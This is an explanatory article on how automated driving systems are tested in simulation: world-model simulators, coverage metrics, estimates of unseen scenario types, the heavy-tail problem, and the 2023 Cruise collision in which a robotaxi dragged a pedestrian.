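A world model is a generative model, trained on large amounts of video or driving data, that predicts the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February as part of a simulation programme in which its system drives billions of virtual miles. In one example, the simulation follows a real event, then continues with generated camera and lidar images while the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*,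 the model builds on a general world model from Google DeepMind and can show elephants on the road, tornadoes and flooded streets.

A generator extends testing to situations that an ordinary parameter space leaves out. Nobody has to design an elephant or write a rule for how a wet hedge reflects the evening sun. But a generator doesn't show how often a scene occurs on real roads, and a detector may respond differently to a real flood than to a convincing picture of one.

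The recordings also limit what a world model can learn about unusual actions. They contain many drivers who braked in time for a cut-in and very few who braked a second too late on a slippery road. A failing ADS takes actions that are rare in the recordings, so the model has to extrapolate what happens next. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call this the action-coverage gap in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. They consider it more serious for world models than for reconstructed scenes, because there is no recording to compare an invented future with.

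Errors can also build up during a run. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a world model connected to a driving model and explains that both gradually diverge from the recorded drive. The driving model reacts to generated images, and the world model continues from its own earlier output. If a pedestrian fades from one image, the next may contain no pedestrian, and the car will drive on as if the road were empty.

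*Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026) reports checks of a world-model simulation in which the recorded human driving completed all 90 test events. When the planner received generated versions of real images, its four-second plans ended a median of 0.15 m from those it made with the real images, and its decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of images. These checks show that the simulator seldom causes a false failure in recorded situations. They provide less evidence about a car that leaves the recorded path, and the other road users in the simulation kept to their recorded movements whatever the car did.

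The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions the assumption that a model with a better video score is a better simulator. Oefinger and colleagues tested this on two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better image quality was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that better image quality doesn't guarantee that a model follows actions more accurately.

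Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated scenes look plausible and remain stable |
| L1 | Different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different scenes |
| L2 | The simulator is valid under stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and refuses other inputs |
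| L3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused a failure |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

A pass or fail counts as safety evidence only at L4. The researchers measured L0, L1 and part of L2, and they note that there is not yet a general method for recognising inputs outside the training data. L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce. Developers will therefore find the higher levels hardest to reach for the rare combinations that testers look for.

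### Deciding which generated runs count

Until developers can show that a world model is valid, testers have to examine its runs individually. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes tracking these runs by recording what testers requested, what the simulator produced, and what is left after an audit. If testers request a pedestrian on a rainy night and get an empty road in daylight, the run doesn't count towards the request.

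Suppose testers request 50 parameter combinations and 40 of them appear in the runs. An audit then removes runs in which an error in the map, the physics or the generator caused the apparent danger, leaving only 25 combinations supported by valid runs. Coverage based on requests would be 100%, but valid coverage is 25/50, or 50%. Repeated failures count only once when the audit measures variety.

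Cui and colleagues applied the method to 1,219 events from TeraSim, the Michigan group's simulator. They classed 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of road on the map didn't connect. Judging by the totals, all the artefacts appear to have been cases of hard braking, and every collision appears to have counted as valid. A count of alarms can therefore include many artefacts, but these results don't show that most simulated crashes are false.

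The researchers then selected 100 events in different ways. Selecting only for coverage gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their method gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with nearly the same coverage. The comparison is partly circular, because the method penalises events already labelled "artefact". Assigning that label is the difficult part. In a check of 141 events, two rounds of labelling agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about duplicates, however, and the two rounds agreed on which events were artefacts.

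In another experiment, Cui and colleagues requested 360 drives from DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images. They asked for conditions such as fog at dawn and rain at night. The software completed 174 of 180 drives lasting 5 seconds, but only 130 of 180 lasting 7.5 seconds. The experiment wasn't designed to judge how realistic the images were.

For a learned detector, realism is the main difficulty. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a generated sunset, an auditor has to decide whether real glare would have caused the same miss or the generator rendered the pedestrian badly. A slightly wrong reflection is harder to recognise as an error than a disconnected road.

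The method also includes a rule for when to stop testing. Testers can stop when further runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare and no required combination is missing. In one trial, testing stopped after 66 runs. A failure that occurs in one run in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 66 random runs, so the rule can end testing long before such a failure appears.

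### An international standard for simulators

*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) reports on ISO/PAS 34506, a publicly available specification (PAS) that gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging virtual test environments. ISO can publish a PAS faster than a full standard. Researchers at the University of Warwick and the Canadian transport ministry led the work.

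The document covers a simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the cut-in, a manufacturer might compare simulated braking with track measurements, document how it checks each change to the simulator, and explain why a model without glare is suitable for testing the planner but not the camera. Including use as a separate level is sensible because the same simulator can be adequate for one test and misleading for another.

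According to Highways News, the results can support an application under the 2026 UN rules but don't replace the rules' own requirements. The approval authority still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. No single tolerance would suit every test, because an error of 10 cm hardly matters when a car cuts in 25 m ahead but can determine whether a parking car touches a wall. Someone also has to choose the conditions in which to compare the simulator with reality, and a comparison in dry daylight provides little evidence of the simulator's accuracy with a low sun on a wet road.

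Learned simulators will need the most judgement. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated driving company that contributed to the document, welcomed it and hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests the first edition doesn't fully deal with world models. A manufacturer that wants to use generated sunsets as evidence may therefore have to convince the authority case by case that its detector responds to them as it would to real ones.

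## Measuring coverage and estimating what has not been seen

Even with a trustworthy simulator, a manufacturer has to show that it has tested enough. UN Regulation 185 requires reasonable coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) but gives no figure. The European project SUNRISE developed the Safety Assurance Framework, a procedure for collecting evidence that enough testing has been done. The framework builds on an earlier UN proposal for assessing automated driving.

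As in PEGASUS, engineers create scenarios from recordings or expert knowledge and store them in databases. To test an automated driving system (ADS), they retrieve scenarios that fit its ODD, fix the parameter values and choose where to run each test, for example in simulation or on a proving ground. They check the coverage, evaluate the results and assemble a safety case, which leads to a pass or a fail. If they need more evidence, they retrieve more scenarios. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in service. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety throughout.

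Engineers need metrics to describe the scenarios at each stage. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review for the project, sorts these metrics into six types: completeness, coverage, criticality, diversity, exposure and complexity. Criticality metrics such as time to collision (TTC) also help engineers decide which scenarios to keep in simulation.

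Complexity, meaning how challenging a scenario is, has no accepted definition. One formula for human drivers adds the number of actions a task requires to the number of ways to perform it, then multiplies the sum by the number of outside stimuli. A driver who has to do two things, can do them in three ways and has to watch four road users gets (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. Other metrics use weighted sums that include lighting and hidden objects, but someone has to choose the weights. A scene that is simple for a person can also be hard for a detector. For example, the construction worker whom SMIRK rejected was alone on a country road in clear daylight.

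De Gelder and colleagues adopt two requirements for coverage from earlier work. Testers should be able to express it as a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet the first requirement because it has no upper limit. Neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total.

### A coverage score worked through

One metric that meets both requirements comes from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*. Engineers list scenario categories, such as cut-ins, and tags for relevant features of the ODD, such as rain. They want at least n scenarios for every pair of a tag and a category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the score is

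Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose that a small database has these (invented) counts:

| Tag | Cut-in | Braking lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry nearby | 40 | 25 |
| Rain | 12 | 6 |
| Low sun | 3 | 0 |

With n = 10, the six cells contribute 10, 10, 10, 6, 3 and 0, which total 39 out of a possible 60, so coverage is 65%. The 40 cut-ins near a lorry count as only 10, so they can't make up for the missing low-sun cases. With n = 1, coverage of the same database is five out of six, or 83%.

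The score can reach 100% without a single cut-in that has both rain and low sun, because the metric counts each tag separately. Adding a tag for each combination would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

The researchers applied the metric to the highD motorway recordings, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. The tags described only the types, positions and movements of vehicles, so the 100% figure does not measure coverage of weather or light conditions.

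They also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining time, no other vehicle matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. That category would include ISO's example of a car that brakes for a road sign on an empty motorway, but it would also include every uneventful minute with no vehicle ahead, so reaching 100% wouldn't show that anyone had tested the dangerous case.

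Some metrics instead measure coverage inside the ADS. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. It doesn't depend on a list of tags, but activating a neuron doesn't show that the network responds correctly.

### Comparing traffic patterns

Tags become unwieldy when many vehicles interact. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, February 2026) proposes describing each moment in traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node with a type, a speed and a lane. Edges connect road users that follow each other, drive side by side or travel in opposite directions. A program then searches each graph for smaller patterns, such as a cut-out at an intersection, regardless of how many other vehicles are present.

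Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 patterns, which covered 62% of the nodes in their data. They compared 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse dataset, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes that they generated in the CARLA simulator:

| Pattern | Share of real scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
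| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The last row shows a missing combination that separate scores for following and overtaking could miss. The method can also find missing values within a pattern. When a car had another vehicle ahead of it and one beside it, the simulation contained too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s. These gaps come from the researchers' own script for generating traffic, so they don't show what CARLA can do.

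The researchers also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. Testers could then look for regions with real scenes but no simulated ones, without defining patterns first. But the network's input contains only the road users' types, speeds, lane changes and positions relative to each other and to intersections, so the same traffic produces the same 192 numbers in fog and in sunshine.

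Camera images could supply some of the missing information. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to label real drives with 95 types of conflict from a study of human drivers. To save computing time, the model uses features that the vehicle's perception system has already calculated. If that system overlooked a pedestrian, the label may miss the conflict too.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

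None of these scores guarantees that the ADS is safe between the tested values. *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, by Hungar of the German Aerospace Center, proposes a stopping rule that would give this guarantee. A program explores the parameter space of a finite set of logical scenarios until its tests meet a coverage criterion. Meeting the criterion is enough to conclude that the system is safe in all of those scenarios, under certain assumptions about the system's inner workings and how the safety of a traffic situation can be expressed mathematically.

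Such a rule needs assumptions. As a simplified example, suppose engineers know that changing the initial gap in a cut-in by 1 m changes the smallest distance between the vehicles by at most 2 m. If the vehicles stay at least 4 m apart in a run that starts with a gap of 30 m, they can't collide at any initial gap between 28 and 32 m. If they come within 1 m of each other, the run rules out collisions only for initial gaps within half a metre of the one tested. The program can stop when these intervals cover the whole range of gaps.

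Engineers can draw this conclusion only if they know the 2 m limit. A system with a learned detector may have no such limit, because a slightly lower sun can make the detector miss a car. The guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate and covers only the chosen logical scenarios. The number of runs needed to fill the space still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Hungar described the procedure as a concept that researchers were still implementing and testing.

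### From the parameter space to the road

All these methods compare tests or recordings with something engineers already have, such as a list of tags, a set of real scenes or a range of gaps. A programme can therefore cover its whole parameter space and still miss much of what happens on the road. To estimate how much it misses, testers need to know how likely a vehicle is to meet something that isn't on their list, which the SOTIF standard calls an unknown scenario.

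Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the question in their title as a coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets with one picture each and wants to know how many it takes to get every picture. Here, the pictures are scenario types and the packets are encounters in recorded traffic. Since an unknown type has no recorded frequency, they add an imaginary type with probability p. They then simulate the collection many times to find how many encounters it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with 95% probability.

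If the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, detecting it with 95% probability takes approximately 3/p encounters, where p is its share of all encounters. The test distances in the first section were calculated the same way. A type that makes up one in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 encounters to detect, or about 46,000 for 99% probability. In one of the researchers' examples, 50,000 recorded encounters belong to 45 types, so the researchers conclude with 99% confidence that no further type is as common as one in 10,000. To rule out a type that makes up one in 100,000, they would need about 513,000 encounters.

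The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the whole ODD. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The limit applies to each missing type separately, so a thousand missing types could each be rarer than one in 100,000 and together make up almost 1% of traffic.

### Counting the types seen once

The Good–Turing estimate deals with that total. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it for a similar problem: estimating how much of a population belongs to types missing from a sample. In the notation of *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the estimated share is

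P₀ = |E₁| / l

where |E₁| is the number of types seen exactly once and l is the size of the sample. If testers record 10,000 encounters and 40 types occur only once, the probability that the next encounter belongs to a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

This works because an encounter's type is missing from the other 9,999 encounters only if that encounter is the sole example of its type. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters, so the probability that a randomly picked encounter is of a type not found in the rest of the sample is 0.4%. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes a sample with one fewer encounter, but the average error here is at most 1/10,000.

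A fleet that has a million such encounters can therefore expect about 4,000 that belong to none of the recorded types. The estimate doesn't show how many of these are dangerous. An ADS may handle most of them without trouble and still fail in a type that testers have recorded hundreds of times.

### What counts as a type

Both estimates depend on how engineers divide traffic into types. If they record every cut-in as one type, they will soon stop finding new types. If they also distinguish the angle of the sun and the clothing of every pedestrian, almost every encounter is the only one of its type. The Good–Turing estimate could then rise from 0.4% to nearly 100% for the same recordings.

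Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured this effect on highD. A neural network sorted about 14,000 three-second scenarios into categories by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The researchers then applied the coupon collector's method at 95% probability:

| Categories | Scenarios needed if the new type is 1 in 1,000 | Scenarios needed if it is 1 in 100,000 |
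|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The dataset meets the one-in-1,000 criterion for completeness with 64 categories but not with 128. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of categories hardly mattered, but most of their examples contained no very rare categories. Dividing scenarios more finely produces some rare categories, which take longer to collect. Coarser categories need less data but are more likely to group different situations together. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

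The scenario frequencies also don't match those on the motorway, because the sample was selected to have roughly equal numbers of scenarios in which a driver kept the lane, moved left and moved right. This balance is reasonable for training the network, but the resulting sample sizes can't show how complete a recording of ordinary traffic is. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a related method that estimates how far the mix of scenarios in a test suite departs from the unknown mix in operation, and gives the result as a range.

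For a learned detector, engineers usually can't draw the right boundaries in advance, as the two male figures in the SMIRK tests showed.

### The heavy tail

Developers could accept that some types are missing, release the vehicle and fix each problem as it appears. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may hardly help. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 presentation at a NASA workshop, he compared two vehicles that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Testers drive each vehicle for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

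| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | practically all | about 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | very long | 1.01 million miles |

The vehicle with many kinds of surprise has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each rare event adds almost nothing to the risk but together they dominate it. A thousand successful repairs reduce its rate of surprises by only 1%. Combinations of parameters are a plausible source of such a tail. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes this connection, explaining that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners and that a repair in one doesn't fix the others. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that the individual parts of a combination can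 be familiar. For example, a person holding a pole with a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting a hand on it or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow".

The Good–Turing estimate can help developers tell which of the two vehicles they have. After 100 million miles, each vehicle will have met about 100 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 of these will each be the only one of its kind seen so far, whereas if there are 100,000 kinds, almost all of them will be. Developers can therefore recognise a heavy tail long before the billion miles are over, provided they can decide when two surprises are of the same kind.

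Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise. If retraining after each of the 1,000 surprises also removed 49 related kinds, without overlap, half of the 100,000 would disappear and the distance between surprises would double. Koopman's summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), accepts that generalising from observed events to whole classes will help. But retraining can fail to fix even the case it targets. In the more recent article, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, and suspects that such problems are harder to correct in end-to-end models.

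The SUNRISE framework addresses incomplete testing by monitoring vehicles in service. Manufacturers check whether the vehicles remain safe, compare the real frequency of scenarios with the frequency assumed in the safety case, and add new scenarios to the databases. A fleet covers far more distance than a test programme, so it quickly finds the more common unforeseen situations. A vehicle can also be safe in situations that nobody has tested if it slows down when it is uncertain. Waymo's cars must have encountered many situations missing from their training data, yet they have had far fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark.

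The approach works less well when the first occurrence is severe, or when many vehicles meet the same surprise before anyone can fix the software. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that weather or a public event can trigger rare failures at the same time. A power cut could leave hundreds of cars facing dark traffic lights on the same evening. Fleet growth adds to the problem, because driving ten times as far brings ten times as many surprises if the rate per mile stays the same.

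### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how ordinary conditions can combine in unexpected ways. It involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Earlier that year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had asked Cruise to halve its active fleet after a crash with a fire truck that caused an injury (Koopman, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel, commissioned by Cruise, reconstructed the October collision with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

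A driverless Cruise car and a human-driven car crossed an intersection side by side at night. A pedestrian was walking across ahead of them against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one when the other car hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph.

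A catalogue like those in the earlier sections would probably have included some of these conditions and left out others:

| Condition | Likely parameter in a catalogue? |
|---|---|
| Darkness and street lighting | Yes |
| Pedestrian crossing against the signal | Yes |
| Pedestrian stopping in the neighbouring lane | Possibly, if the walking path can include a stop |
| Another car hitting the pedestrian | Unlikely, since catalogues concentrate on collisions with the ego vehicle |
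| Pedestrian thrown into the ego vehicle's lane | Unlikely, since models of pedestrians usually only walk or run |
| Pedestrian trapped under the ego vehicle | Unlikely, since most test runs end at the first collision |

Better coverage of the first three conditions might have made the car approach more cautiously, for example by slowing down because someone was standing in the next lane. But the car dragged the pedestrian because of how it responded after the first impact. According to Exponent, the system misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the system didn't classify or track them. A criticality metric such as TTC could not have helped at this point, because the collision had already happened.

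Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. In its recall report to NHTSA, it estimated that without the change a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula from the first section, testers would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

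Testers could have examined this response without predicting how the pedestrian would end up under the car. Many sequences of events can leave a person lying in front of, beside or underneath a vehicle, but they result in far fewer positions. For example, five positions, four directions of impact and two lighting conditions give 40 starting points for testing what the car does next. Engineers would still have to vary how the person appears to the sensors, but they could leave out most of the earlier traffic.

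Testers still have to think of testing what happens after a crash. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the terminology of industry safety standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards and carrying over assumptions from vehicles with human supervision. After hitting someone, a robotaxi has to detect that it needs help and wait for it, whereas a human driver can get out and look under the car. In the article on edge cases, Koopman writes that a remote assistant may have to find out whether something might be under the tyres, and estimates that understanding a complex situation could take tens of seconds. Remaining stationary gives the assistant that time, although a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance.
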